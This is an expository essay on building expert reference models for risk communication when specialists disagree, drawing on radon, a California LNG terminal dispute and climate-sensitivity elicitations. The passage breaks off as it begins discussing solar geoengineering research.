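# Building an Expert Reference Model When the Experts Disagree

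## What an expert reference model is, and how disagreement complicates it

An expert reference model is an account of what causes a risk, what harm it does and what controls it. Researchers build it from specialists' knowledge and use it as the standard against which they compare lay people's beliefs. It is part of the mental-models approach, a method of risk communication that a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 1990. Here, a mental model is a person's informal picture of how something works, such as where a gas comes from, how it does harm and whether anything can stop it. Researchers have used the approach to study radon in homes, climate change, HIV, vaccines, storm surges and dozens of other subjects.

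The approach is easiest to apply when experts agree. On many risks they do not, so a researcher who wants to know whether the public understands a risk must first decide which expert's account to compare public beliefs with. This problem has come up for climate change, underground carbon dioxide storage, low doses of carcinogens and earthquakes, and it comes up again for artificial intelligence.

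### The steps of a mental-models study

*Risk Communication* (2002), by the engineer M. Granger Morgan, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, is the method's manual. The first step is to build the expert reference model, an influence diagram in which boxes stand for factors and arrows show which factors affect others. Researchers then hold open-ended interviews, in which people talk about the risk in their own words while the interviewer uses the diagram to keep track of the topics. Interviews take time, so researchers can't hold enough of them to show how common a belief is. To measure that, they write a questionnaire based on the interviews and send it to a larger sample. They then draft a message and test it on readers before publication.

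Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff give a slightly different sequence in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). They drop the questionnaire as a separate step and begin by talking with the audience. Researchers ask people what they are trying to decide and what options they have, then ask scientists for the relevant knowledge. To test drafts, they recommend the think-aloud protocol, in which readers say whatever comes to mind as they read. This shows what readers find unclear, misinterpret, or look for and cannot find.

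Researchers use the expert reference model at each stage of a study. It supplies the interview topics, lets them identify what is correct, mistaken or missing in lay people's statements, and limits the message to what a person needs for the decision at hand. In the radon study, for example, interviewees assumed that the gas was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic waste at an abandoned industrial site. Radon decays within days, and a householder can stop more from coming in. Without an expert model, a researcher would have recorded that belief among many others, with no way to tell that it could keep people from fixing their houses, while an error about which rocks give off the gas would do no harm. The writer of the message would then have to rely on intuition, as Morgan and colleagues say the health and safety professions had done for most of their warnings.

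The public can also correct the experts. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya of a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. Farmers rejected the dip, and the experts did not know why until the interviews showed that consumers feared the disinfectant and did not want to buy treated birds. When an interview brings up a factor like this, the researchers add it to the diagram, and if nobody on the team knows the subject, they bring in a scientist who does.

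### Drawing an influence diagram

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to show uncertain decisions compactly to the people who had to make them. Each box, or node, stands for a factor. Strictly, an arrow from one node to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second, as knowing a patient's age changes the prediction of severe COVID-19. In diagrams of physical hazards, an arrow usually also means that the first factor affects the second.

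Household radon makes a convenient example, because specialists agree on the outline. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and rock into buildings, where people breathe in its decay products, which can cause lung cancer. One way to draw the diagram is to start from the harm and ask, at each node, what affects it. Lung cancer depends on the radiation dose to the lungs and on smoking. The dose depends on the radon level in the house and on the hours a person spends there, and the radon level depends on the ground, the floor and the ventilation. The householder's decisions go in last, at the points where they can change something. The result has ten arrows:

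| From | To | Why the arrow is there |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in the soil | Radon level indoors | The ground is the main source |
| Cracks and gaps in the floor | Radon level indoors | Gas enters through them |
| Ventilation | Radon level indoors | Outside air dilutes the gas |
| Radon level indoors | Dose to the lungs | People breathe the gas and its decay products |
| Hours spent at home | Dose to the lungs | More hours mean more exposure |
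| Dose to the lungs | Lung cancer (outcome) | Radiation damages lung tissue |
| Smoking | Lung cancer (outcome) | Smokers run a much higher risk at the same dose |
| Radon level indoors | Test result | A test kit measures the level |
| Test result | Decision to fix the house | The householder knows the result before choosing |
| Decision to fix the house | Radon level indoors | A fan and pipe draw the gas out from under the floor |

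Another decision, whether to test, comes before the test result. The arrow from the test result to the later decision represents information, and the other arrows represent physical effects.

Numbers can go on the arrows. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative's *Radon Risk Chart–A*, a classroom sheet that reprints figures from 1988, assumes that people spend about 18 hours a day at home. For someone who lives with a reading of 10 picocuries per liter, the chart implies a lifetime risk of 30 to 120 in 1,000. Someone who is at home for only 9 hours has half that risk, 15 to 60 in 1,000. The figures are old, but they illustrate how specialists can treat the arrow from time at home to dose as a simple proportion, while the arrow from dose to cancer has a fourfold range even within one chart.

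One can also arrive at the same diagram by following the gas forward from the soil, or by adapting the structure of a diagram for a similar hazard. Whatever the route, Morgan and colleagues, in the manual's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, tie the diagram to the decisions that the message will inform. The experts may help define those decisions, since they know what can reduce the risk. The decisions then determine what the diagram includes, because an expert on radon knows far more about it than a householder needs. The drafting goes back and forth between the published science, the specialists and the intended audience. According to the caption in *Risk Analysis and Human Behavior*, researchers used their radon diagram, for a home with a crawl space, both as a standard and as a way to organize lay people's beliefs.

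### One terminal, three answers

According to the chapter, no single expert needs to hold all the knowledge in an expert model. A geologist knows how gas moves through soil, a builder knows foundations, an epidemiologist knows lung cancer, and the diagram joins what they know. This works as long as the pieces fit together. If two specialists hold incompatible views of the same piece, merging their views produces a diagram that neither would endorse.

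A dispute over a gas terminal in California shows how specialists come to disagree. Natural gas turns liquid at about −162 °C and shrinks to a six-hundredth of its volume, which makes it worth shipping. If a tank ruptures, the liquid evaporates into a flammable cloud that drifts until it catches fire or thins out. In 1974 the Western LNG Terminal Company, representing several Californian gas utilities, applied to build import terminals at three sites on the coast. By the late 1970s the state had narrowed the choice to one remote site, Point Conception. In *The Role of Risk Assessment in a Political Decision Process*, Lathrop and Linnerooth (1981) count seven major risk assessments for the three sites. They think such studies are bound to conflict where data are scarce, and that regulators should treat them as evidence rather than facts.

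Three of the assessments covered Point Conception. Science Applications, Inc. (SAI) did one for the company, Arthur D. Little, Inc. (ADL) did one for the state's utilities commission, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had to review the plans, did its own. Stoto's working paper *What to Do When the Experts Disagree* (1982) compares the three, and Mandl and Lathrop's *Liquefied Energy Gas Terminal Risk* (1983) compares them in greater technical detail.

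| Assessor | What it covered | People at risk | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAI | Ships, transfer, storage tanks | 90 | An accident with 10 to 100 deaths: 1 chance in 29 billion a year |
| ADL | Ships, transfer, storage tanks | More than 80 | An accident with ten or more casualties: once in 100 million years |
| FERC | Ships only | 15 | Expected deaths a year, and risk per exposed person |

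SAI put the largest possible death toll at 54, so its band of 10 to 100 covers every accident with ten or more deaths. ADL's probability of such an accident is about 290 times SAI's. SAI also assumed larger ships and more tanks than ADL, so the gap would be wider on equal assumptions. The comparison cannot include FERC, which never calculated the chance of ten deaths.

Stoto calls some of these differences spurious because the assessors looked at different parts of the terminal, assumed different populations and reported their results in different units. Agreeing in advance on the plant and the measure would have prevented these differences. It is usually too late to correct them afterwards, since changing an assumption means redoing most of the calculation. Anyone mapping what experts disagree about has to set these differences aside first. Bias could also explain some of the differences,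 given who paid for the studies, and Stoto points out that SAI's figure for ship collisions was far below FERC's. But when Mandl and Lathrop ranked the three studies issue by issue, they found that none was consistently more cautious than the others.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The remaining disagreements are of three kinds, which affect an expert reference model differently. A National Academies report on radon, following the International Atomic Energy Agency, separates two sources of error that correspond to the first distinction. One is formulating the conceptual model, meaning the influence diagram, and the other is estimating the values that go into it.

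In a parameter disagreement, experts accept the same causal diagram but give different numbers. FERC and SAI both assumed that each person whom the drifting cloud reaches has the same small chance *p* of igniting it, with a stove or a car. After *n* people, the probability that the cloud has caught fire is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. No hard data exist for *p*. FERC judged it to be 0.0025 and SAI judged it to be 0.1, forty times as high. Fewer than 130 people lived within ten kilometers of Point Conception. With *n* = 130, the formula gives a little under a 30% chance of ignition for FERC's value and near certainty for SAI's.

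Stoto takes SAI's higher value to mean more deaths, but Mandl and Lathrop show that this depends on the site. At Wilhelmshaven in Germany, with 43,000 people inside the same radius, either value makes ignition certain, but with FERC's lower value the cloud drifts further into the town before it burns. So the value that predicts more deaths at one site can predict fewer at another, even though the diagram is the same for both.

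A structural disagreement is one about which factors matter or how they are connected. ADL, FERC and SAI all built their models of the drifting cloud from the same measurements of small spills, but as the wind drops, the cloud travels farther in the ADL and FERC models and less far in SAI's. For a spill of 30,000 cubic meters in stable air, FERC predicted that the cloud would drift 18 kilometers in a wind of 25 kilometers an hour and 27 kilometers in a wind of 9. For a somewhat larger spill, SAI predicted 3.5 kilometers in a wind of 25 kilometers an hour and 2 kilometers in a wind of 11. Experiments could not settle the matter because the largest test spill on water had been 200 cubic meters. A reviewer compared the ADL and SAI models and found that their predictions agreed within the range of uncertainty, so both remained acceptable.

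The assessors also differed on what belonged in the diagram. SAI considered ship collisions but not groundings. ADL included tank failure in storms, which SAI left out, and SAI included an earthquake that breaks several tanks at once, which ADL left out.

Value disagreement concerns what counts as harm, or how much risk is acceptable. FERC judged the risk at Point Conception comparable to that from natural events and therefore acceptable. Mandl and Lathrop object that an analyst has no legitimate authority to decide that. They also note that the assessments counted only deaths from accidents, although an interruption of the gas supply in a hard winter could kill people too. Choosing a remote site spared the towns but meant building on an unspoiled coast, and two people could accept every probability in all three reports and still disagree about that choice.

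The kind of disagreement matters as soon as an interview begins. Suppose a resident says a spill would be less dangerous on a windy day because the wind would break up the cloud. That is roughly right under the ADL and FERC models but a misconception under SAI's. A researcher using SAI's diagram would write a leaflet to correct it. Disagreement about parameters causes much less trouble, because on every expert's numbers, a cloud can drift some distance before it burns. A resident who says the terminal does not belong on that coast has made no factual error for a leaflet to correct.

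The first two kinds are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Stoto traces most of the spread in the final figures to one number, the probability of a ship collision. But SAI estimated that probability with a computer model of ships moving at random, adjusted to the records of several harbors, while FERC used accident statistics alone. What looks like a disagreement about a value is therefore also a disagreement about how to model collisions.

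### What to do with rival accounts

One way to handle disagreement is to give all the experts the same diagram and ask each to fill in the numbers. Stoto acknowledges that this makes their answers comparable, lets each specialist work on the part he or she knows, and shows which parts are least certain. But he objects that it makes the experts look more certain than they are, because no single diagram is the right one and using only one hides the differences between diagrams.

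Experts can agree on a model's structure and still be wrong, as the Point Conception studies show. All three assessors treated the chance of a collision and the spread of the cloud as independent. But fog makes collisions more likely, and a cloud also travels further in foggy weather, so the model should have arrows from the weather to both. Adding them raises the estimated risk. None of the three assessors included sabotage either. When Stoto asked two colleagues who knew the reports well for their own probabilities, including sabotage, their answers were substantially higher than anything he could get by combining the published figures.

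Averaging the experts' estimates also has problems. Stoto treated the two estimates for ten or more deaths as independent draws on a logarithmic scale and derived a distribution whose 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of about a million, far more than the estimates themselves differ. That was the favorable case, in which experts differ by chance, but they often belong to different schools of thought. On low-level radiation, some scientists held that harm falls in proportion to dose all the way to zero, while others held that there is no harm below a threshold, and the choice between these views changes a risk estimate by many orders of magnitude. Averaging their estimates then gives a value that neither school believes. The average also depends on how many members of each school the researcher happened to ask, which is little evidence of who is right.

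Stoto suggested using a few independent frameworks and letting panels of experts estimate the numbers in each. Researchers who have since faced divided experts have used four compromises. For climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, they printed each specialist's judgment separately, side by side. For solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, they drew one diagram per expert. For leakage from carbon storage, they pooled the experts' probabilities into a single range. For formaldehyde and for earthquakes, they put the rival models on the branches of a tree and gave each branch a probability.

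## Individual judgments on climate sensitivity, reported side by side

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles from its preindustrial level of 280 parts per million. Economists use it to estimate the value of cutting emissions, and climate scientists have disagreed for decades about how large it is. In 1995, M. Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which climate scientists individually gave their probabilities for it. They drew each scientist's answer as a separate bar and left readers to compare them.

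This is mostly a parameter disagreement. The scientists agree that more carbon dioxide traps more heat and warms the planet, but they differ on how much warming to expect.

### Why the number is uncertain

Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, a change called a radiative forcing. The planet then warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. The feedback parameter λ is the extra heat lost to space for each degree of warming, with a minus sign because the heat is leaving. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb write the resulting warming, called the sensitivity, as S = −F/λ, where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

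Studies of clouds, water vapor and other physical processes give λ a central value of −1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The central value implies a sensitivity of 4 ÷ 1.30, or 3.1 °C. Moving λ by one standard deviation either way gives 2.3 °C and 4.7 °C. The upper value is twice as far from 3.1 °C as the lower one, which makes high sensitivities hard to rule out.

No instrument can measure S, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the planet is still out of balance. Researchers can estimate it by comparing climate models with past temperatures. CCSP (2008), guidance on uncertainty that Morgan, Keith and six colleagues drafted for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, describes one such attempt by Andronova and Schlesinger (2001), who compared a simple model with temperatures since 1856, using 16 accounts of what had warmed and cooled the planet. Their 80,000 runs gave a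 90% range of 1.0 to 9.2 °C. Models also contain many judgments that their builders never state. Where models and data fall short, the guidance therefore recommends asking several leading experts to weigh all the evidence and state their own probabilities.

### The interview

Preparing the questions takes months, and each interview takes several hours. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, warns that hurrying almost always gives shoddy results, partly because the questions end up vague. For example, "the price of gas in 2010" doesn't specify regular or premium, wholesale or retail, the country, or the time of year. Morgan and Keith's 1995 study asked about the change in average global temperature 200 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2008 guidance says that in past studies, differences in how experts understood a question sometimes mattered as much as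 the technique for eliciting their probabilities, or more.

The researchers choose experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a representative sample. They usually visit each expert's office, where the expert can consult papers and occasionally ask a colleague to run an analysis. Most studies publish the participants' names but do not link them to their answers, so that experts can give extreme values without pressure from colleagues.

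The interviewer's main difficulty is that people, including experts, think they know quantities more precisely than they do. One can test this by asking for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time and checking whether more than 2% miss. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* summarizes 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges were generally too narrow. Physicists' uncertainty range for the speed of light was also too narrow, and for more than two decades it excluded the best value known today. According to the 2008 guidance, using encyclopedia questions to show experts their overconfidence does little to reduce it, but asking them how they could be wrong helps considerably.

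The interviewer asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who begin with a best estimate usually move too little from it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Morgan illustrates the procedure by asking a colleague how long his frequent drive to the airport takes in normal traffic, with no major accident or ice storm. The colleague first says at most 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. For the minimum, he calculates from 30 miles at 60 miles an hour and says 25 to 30 minutes.

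Morgan then asks about points in between, and the colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes under 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes over 40. These answers can be plotted on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the drive takes no longer than a given time. That probability is 0.35 at 40 minutes, 0.98 at 60 and 1 at 65. A straight line between the first two points crosses 0.5 at about 45 minutes, so the colleague's first answer for the longest possible drive was close to the middle of his more considered range.

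To test a climate scientist's bound, the interviewer picks a value slightly beyond it, or cites a published result that contradicts it, and asks how such a value could come about. If the expert can explain it, the interviewer suggests moving the bound. Some experts give much wider ranges once reminded that surprises count, although the question already covered every possible value.

Morgan's group also has experts sort cards. Before the visits, the researchers and the experts together write a card for each factor that might influence the quantity, and they add blank cards for factors that an expert thinks are missing. The expert sorts the cards first by how strongly each factor influences the quantity, then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ because scientists may understand a strong influence well, as they do the heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide.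 Card sorting resembles the first stage of drawing an influence diagram, and the researchers can see from it whether two experts who give different numbers are thinking about the same factors.

Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and has no reputation in the field to protect. When an expert's answer conflicts with published work, the colleague points this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work and discounts it, for instance because of doubts about how the group that published it calibrates its instrument. This is how two scientists who have read the same papers can give different numbers.

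### Numbers in place of "likely"

The interviewer does not accept words such as "likely" as answers. In 1997 Morgan asked members of the executive committee of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they attached to words the agency planned to use in its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by four orders of magnitude, as far apart as one chance in two and one in 20,000. The highest probability they would call "not likely" varied by more than five orders. The two terms overlapped, so two members with the same probability in mind could disagree on whether to call a chemical likely or not likely to cause cancer.

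The few advisers knew the subject well, so inexperience does not explain the spread. Morgan points out that the same person may use a word differently in another context, and that vague words can hide disagreements between experts about mechanisms. Two scientists may both call severe warming "unlikely" but assign it different probabilities.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, responded by defining its likelihood terms as probability ranges. In its 2001 report, "likely" meant a probability of 66 to 90%, "very likely" 90 to 99% and "medium likelihood" 33 to 66%. Readers can also use the numbers to combine statements. If two independent findings are both likely at 70%, the probability that both are true is 49%, which is only medium likelihood. A reader who had only the words could easily assume that a conclusion that depends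 on several likely statements is itself likely.

### What the scientists answered

Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists for the 1995 study. Their chart gives each scientist a horizontal line from the lowest to the highest value the scientist thought possible, a box for the middle half of the probability, and dots for the mean and the best estimate. All but one gave similar answers on climate sensitivity. The scientists' answers varied much more on the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, although the two quantities are closely related.

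The 2008 guidance notes that scientists had discussed sensitivity widely, which may partly explain why they agreed more closely on it than on the pole-to-equator difference. Everyone in the field knew the published range for sensitivity, but few had a figure in mind for the pole-to-equator difference. If they started from that range, their close agreement on sensitivity is weaker evidence that they were right than it appears, because their judgments were not independent.

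In some elicitations the experts disagreed even on the direction of an effect. In 2001, Morgan and two colleagues asked forest ecologists how a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the carbon stored in trees and soils. On several questions, some ecologists predicted an increase and others a decrease. Averaging their answers would give a result near zero, suggesting little change, which the ecologists did not believe.

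In 2006, Morgan, Peter Adams and Keith published a study of aerosols, fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. Each of 24 experts gave a 90% credible interval for the total aerosol forcing. The 2008 guidance compares these intervals with the 90% interval in the IPCC's 2007 report. Thirteen experts had a lower bound clearly below the IPCC's, allowing for stronger cooling, and seven had an upper bound above the IPCC's, allowing for weaker cooling.

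The comparison alone does not support the guidance's conclusion that the IPCC's range may have been overconfident. A panel whose members contribute different evidence can justify a narrower range than any of them could alone. But a panel can also narrow its range because members defer to each other or drop extreme views, and the published range doesn't show which happened. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan proposes that the IPCC interview its authors one by one before they start working toward a consensus. Readers could then compare the individual ranges with the final one and ask what evidence had narrowed it.

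In *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face and presented three scenarios in which radiative forcing rose and then stabilized at different levels. All 14 scientists ranked the response of clouds to warming as their largest source of uncertainty about future temperature, but they agreed much less on the temperature itself. For a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C.

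The researchers also asked about equilibrium sensitivity. The IPCC had said in 2007 that it was likely to lie between 2 and 4.5 °C, which left a probability of 0.05 to 0.17 for higher values. Ten of the 14 experts assigned a probability above 0.17 to values over 4.5 °C. A committee statement built around the likely range would have given readers little idea that most of these scientists gave very high values so much probability.

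### The case against pooling

Morgan and Keith have long argued against merging such answers into one distribution. According to the 2008 guidance, the basic reason is that experts in an elicitation are not a random sample whose average approaches the truth. One expert, perhaps the outlier, may be right and all the others wrong. Morgan, like Stoto, objects that an average across rival schools may represent nobody's judgment. A pooled figure can also hide who disagrees with whom. For example, natural and social scientists differed systematically in the estimates of climate damage that the economist William Nordhaus elicited in 1994.

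Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that difficulty in combining experts is a warning that the analysis has been set up badly. In his view, analysts too often write as if for a benevolent world dictator who will weigh all the costs and benefits of climate policy at once. Such an analysis needs one value for every quantity, even where experts disagree most. The guidance recommends running the analysis separately with each expert's judgments to see whether the differences change the decision. A deep disagreement may determine the choice of policy or barely affect it.

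These arguments come largely from one circle of researchers, since Keith and Morgan worked together on most of the studies and on the 2008 guidance. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) treats combining experts as sensible in some cases but not in others. His talk based on the article includes a stricter rule, that analysts should never combine experts' distributions if the result will be fed into a non-linear model.

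That rule is too broad when only one input is uncertain. Suppose expert A is sure that λ is −1 and expert B is sure that it is −2. The non-linear formula S = −F/λ gives 4 °C for A and 2 °C for B, an average of 3 °C. If an analyst pools their probabilities with equal weights, each value of λ has a probability of one half, so the formula gives 4 °C or 2 °C with equal probability and the average is still 3 °C. The two averages would match for any formula, because this kind of pooling only mixes the experts' distributions in fixed proportions. The analyst would go wrong by averaging the two values of λ first, which gives −1.5 and a sensitivity of 2.7 °C instead of 3 °C.

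Pooling several uncertain inputs separately can seriously distort the result. Suppose a harm occurs only if two steps both happen, and two experts agree that the steps are independent.

| | Step one | Step two | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Product of the averaged steps | | | 0.25 |

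Both experts conclude that the probability of harm is 0.09. An analyst who pools their probabilities for each step and multiplies the results gets 0.25, almost three times as high. This calculation combines A's high probability for the first step with B's high probability for the second, though neither expert considers both steps likely.

The error can also go the other way. If A gives 0.9 to both steps and B gives 0.1 to both, their conclusions are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41, but multiplying the pooled steps still gives 0.25. The average conclusion minus the pooled one equals the covariance of the experts' answers, which is positive when experts who give a high probability to one step tend to give a high one to the other. It is −0.16 in the first case and +0.16 in the second. Pooling step by step gives the average of the experts' conclusions only if the covariance is zero.

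This problem can arise even in a linear model. Suppose A is certain that one cause will produce 1 °C of warming and another 3 °C, while B is certain of the reverse. Both are therefore certain of a 4 °C total. An analyst who pools the estimates for each cause and then draws independently from the two pools will get totals of 2, 4 and 6 °C. The average is correct, but the spread is an artifact of drawing independently.

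Aerosol cooling and climate sensitivity are a real example of inputs that vary together. The more aerosols have offset the forcing from greenhouse gases, the smaller the net forcing has been, and the more sensitive the climate must be to have warmed as much as it has. Marvel and Webb use a warming of 1.03 °C since preindustrial times and a remaining heat imbalance of 0.6 watts per square meter. In the simplest energy balance, these values imply a sensitivity of about 2 °C if the net forcing so far is 2.7 watts per square meter, 3.3 °C if it is 1.8, and about 5 °C if it is 1.4. An expert who thinks aerosol cooling is strong should therefore also think sensitivity is high. Pooling the two quantities separately would produce some results that pair strong aerosol cooling with low sensitivity, which conflicts with the observed warming.

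To avoid this, the analyst can keep each expert's answers together through the whole calculation and, if a pooled figure is necessary, pool only the conclusions. In the two-step example that gives 0.09, the figure both experts reach. But this figure doesn't show that A relies on the second step to prevent the harm and B relies on the first, so they would give different advice on what to guard.

Separate reporting also has a drawback. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in 2001 that the IPCC had published scenarios of future emissions without probabilities, leaving users to work them out for themselves. Morgan cites the complaint in his own criticism of scenarios, but it applies to his charts too. A reader who sees 14 separate bars has no guidance on how much to trust each one, and may average them by eye or ignore the outlier. An engineer who has to choose one height for a sea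 wall will weight the experts somehow, and other people can at least check a weighting that the engineer has written down. Some researchers prefer performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but others doubt that it is advisable.

A chart of individual judgments is most useful while researchers are still finding out what experts disagree about and whether the disagreement matters. But it helps only if the experts can predict the quantity at all. Morgan cautions that people may know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for forecasting it, especially where human behavior determines the outcome. The same doubt applies to forecasts about AI.

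### Whether a single probability is enough

An interviewer who asks for probabilities assumes that the expert has them. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (2013), using a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds five red balls and five blue ones. A second holds ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in both. But many would rather bet on red from the first urn. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Decision theorists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion, and some consider it reasonable when information is scarce.

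The researchers asked 29 climate scientists for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of climate sensitivity, then offered them bets. A scientist whose median was 3 °C, for example, first chose between betting on red and betting on blue in a draw from an urn with 50 balls of each color, for a prize of $50. The second choice was between betting that sensitivity is above 3 °C and betting that it is below. A scientist who was indifferent both times had, in effect, given all four bets a probability of one half. The third choice was between a bet on the urn and a bet on sensitivity. If that scientist preferred one of them, his or her beliefs about sensitivity did not behave like ordinary probabilities. The researchers set up similar bets at the 5th and 95th percentiles and also gave every scientist Ellsberg's original puzzle.

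Five of the 29 scientists (17%) made inconsistent choices about climate sensitivity. Nine made inconsistent choices on Ellsberg's puzzle, including three of those five. So a third of the scientists who were ambiguity-averse with the urns were also inconsistent about sensitivity, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers needed this comparison because a scientist might choose inconsistently for many reasons, and a link with the urns is evidence that ambiguity is the cause.

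The evidence for the link is weak. The P value was 0.083, or 0.045 when the researchers counted only the bets at the 95th percentile. They had expected the strongest effect there, because past temperatures constrain high values of sensitivity least, but the result still rests on a handful of people. Of the 29 scientists, 24 chose as though they had ordinary probabilities. Millner and colleagues argue that this share would be lower for less familiar quantities such as aerosol forcing. That is plausible, but they tested only climate sensitivity.

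The inconsistent choices also had no significant relation to the width of a scientist's range, so a side-by-side chart of ranges would not reveal this kind of uncertainty. The 2008 guidance advises against asking experts how uncertain they are about their own probabilities, on the grounds that a probability already expresses the uncertainty. But it makes an exception for an expert and a comparative novice who both give an event a probability of 0.3. After reading more, the expert might hardly change that figure, while the novice might change it a great deal.

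Researchers can also let experts give a range of probabilities. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked 43 scientists for probability intervals on events such as a major change in the Greenland ice sheet. From these they derived conservative lower bounds on the chance of at least one such event. Millner and colleagues suggest testing for ambiguity before using this method, because experts invited to give an interval will do so whether or not they need one.

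### Comparison with later assessments

In 2020 a group of climate scientists including Marvel and Webb published an assessment based on three lines of evidence: the physics of feedbacks, temperatures since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. It gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Values below 2 °C were difficult to reconcile with any of the three, and the cooling during the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C.

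If the probability outside the 2020 range is split evenly above and below it, about 0.17 lies above 3.9 °C, and less than that lies above 4.5 °C. Ten of the 14 scientists whom Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed in 2010 had given more than 0.17 to values above 4.5 °C. For very high values, the IPCC's 2007 range has held up better than most of these individual judgments. The scientists may still have judged the evidence of the time correctly, and nobody knows the true value yet. But the comparison makes it harder to assume that individuals' wide ranges are sound and the consensus range is too narrow.

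Expert estimates also changed between studies. The percentiles Millner and colleagues collected were similar to those from 2010, and both sets were substantially higher than those from 1995. A reference model based on the 1995 interviews would have needed new interviews within 15 years.

Reviewing the evidence did not remove the need for judgment. The IPCC's 2021 report assigned only medium confidence to its upper bound for sensitivity, largely because the separate lines of evidence did not all support the same bound. The 2020 group had combined the lines by multiplying the probabilities that each one gives to a value of λ. Marvel and Webb point out that with this method, the combined range becomes narrower the less two lines of evidence overlap, so a conflict between them can look like precision. The lines may also be measuring different things, since feedbacks in an ice age may differ from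 those in a warmer world.

A single line of evidence can support different answers. The 2020 group estimated that the ice age was 5 °C colder than the preindustrial climate, with a forcing of −8.4 watts per square meter. Dividing the forcing by the cooling gives a λ of −1.7 and a sensitivity of about 2.4 °C. Another study from the same year estimated a cooling of 6.1 °C and a forcing of −6.8 watts per square meter, which gives a λ of −1.1 and a sensitivity of about 3.6 °C. With uncertainties included, the 5–95% range is 1.2 to 3.7 °C for the first set of estimates and 2.6 to 4.7 °C for the second.

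Marvel and Webb propose a way to include several experts' judgments openly in such an assessment. Each expert states a prior, a probability distribution for λ before seeing the evidence. The organizers use Bayes' theorem to update every prior with the same evidence, then take a weighted average of the results. The experts start with equal weights, which change according to how probable the evidence was under each prior. With two experts, if the evidence was 20 times as probable under one prior as under the other, the weights become about 0.95 and 0.05.

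They illustrate this with three invented experts. A and B begin with different but fairly broad priors and almost agree after the update. C is nearly certain that λ is about −3, a sensitivity of only 1.3 °C, and the evidence barely changes C's mind. Because the evidence was improbable under C's prior, C has little influence on the average. This answers one objection to equal weighting, that a single stubborn expert can distort the result.

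The calculation assumes that the evidence is new to the experts, but real climate scientists already know about the ice ages. If their priors reflect that knowledge, the update counts it twice. The organizers would have to say which evidence the experts should set aside, and experts may find it hard to ignore what they know. The method also offers little protection to a lone expert who is right, since C could be correct and still lose weight if the shared model misinterprets the evidence.

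So it matters a lot who chooses the model. Marvel and Webb want the organizers to choose it and to leave as little as possible to individual experts. An expert who thinks a factor in the model has no effect can set a prior tightly around zero, but Marvel and Webb describe no equivalent for an expert who thinks the model leaves a factor out. If the organizers cannot agree on one model, they list several and give each a probability before the calculation starts, so the experts set priors only on the numbers in models that other people chose.

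## A separate causal map for each expert on solar geoengineering

Experts on solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, disagree about what causes what. Climate scientists who disagree about climate sensitivity can still accept one formula and argue about the size of a parameter, but some geoengineering experts think research on the proposal would protect the public and others think the research is itself a hazard. Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*, therefore drew a separate causal diagram for each of ten experts and let the experts correct their own.

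### The dispute over research

The method experts discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release fine reflective particles at an altitude of 20 to 25 kilometers. According to Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021), reflecting about 0.5 to 1% of incoming sunlight would temporarily and imperfectly offset some of the effects of greenhouse gases. The particles fall out of the air within months, while greenhouse gases persist for centuries to millennia, so aircraft would have to keep releasing particles for as long as people wanted the cooling. Side effects could include slower recovery of the ozone layer and large changes in regional rainfall.

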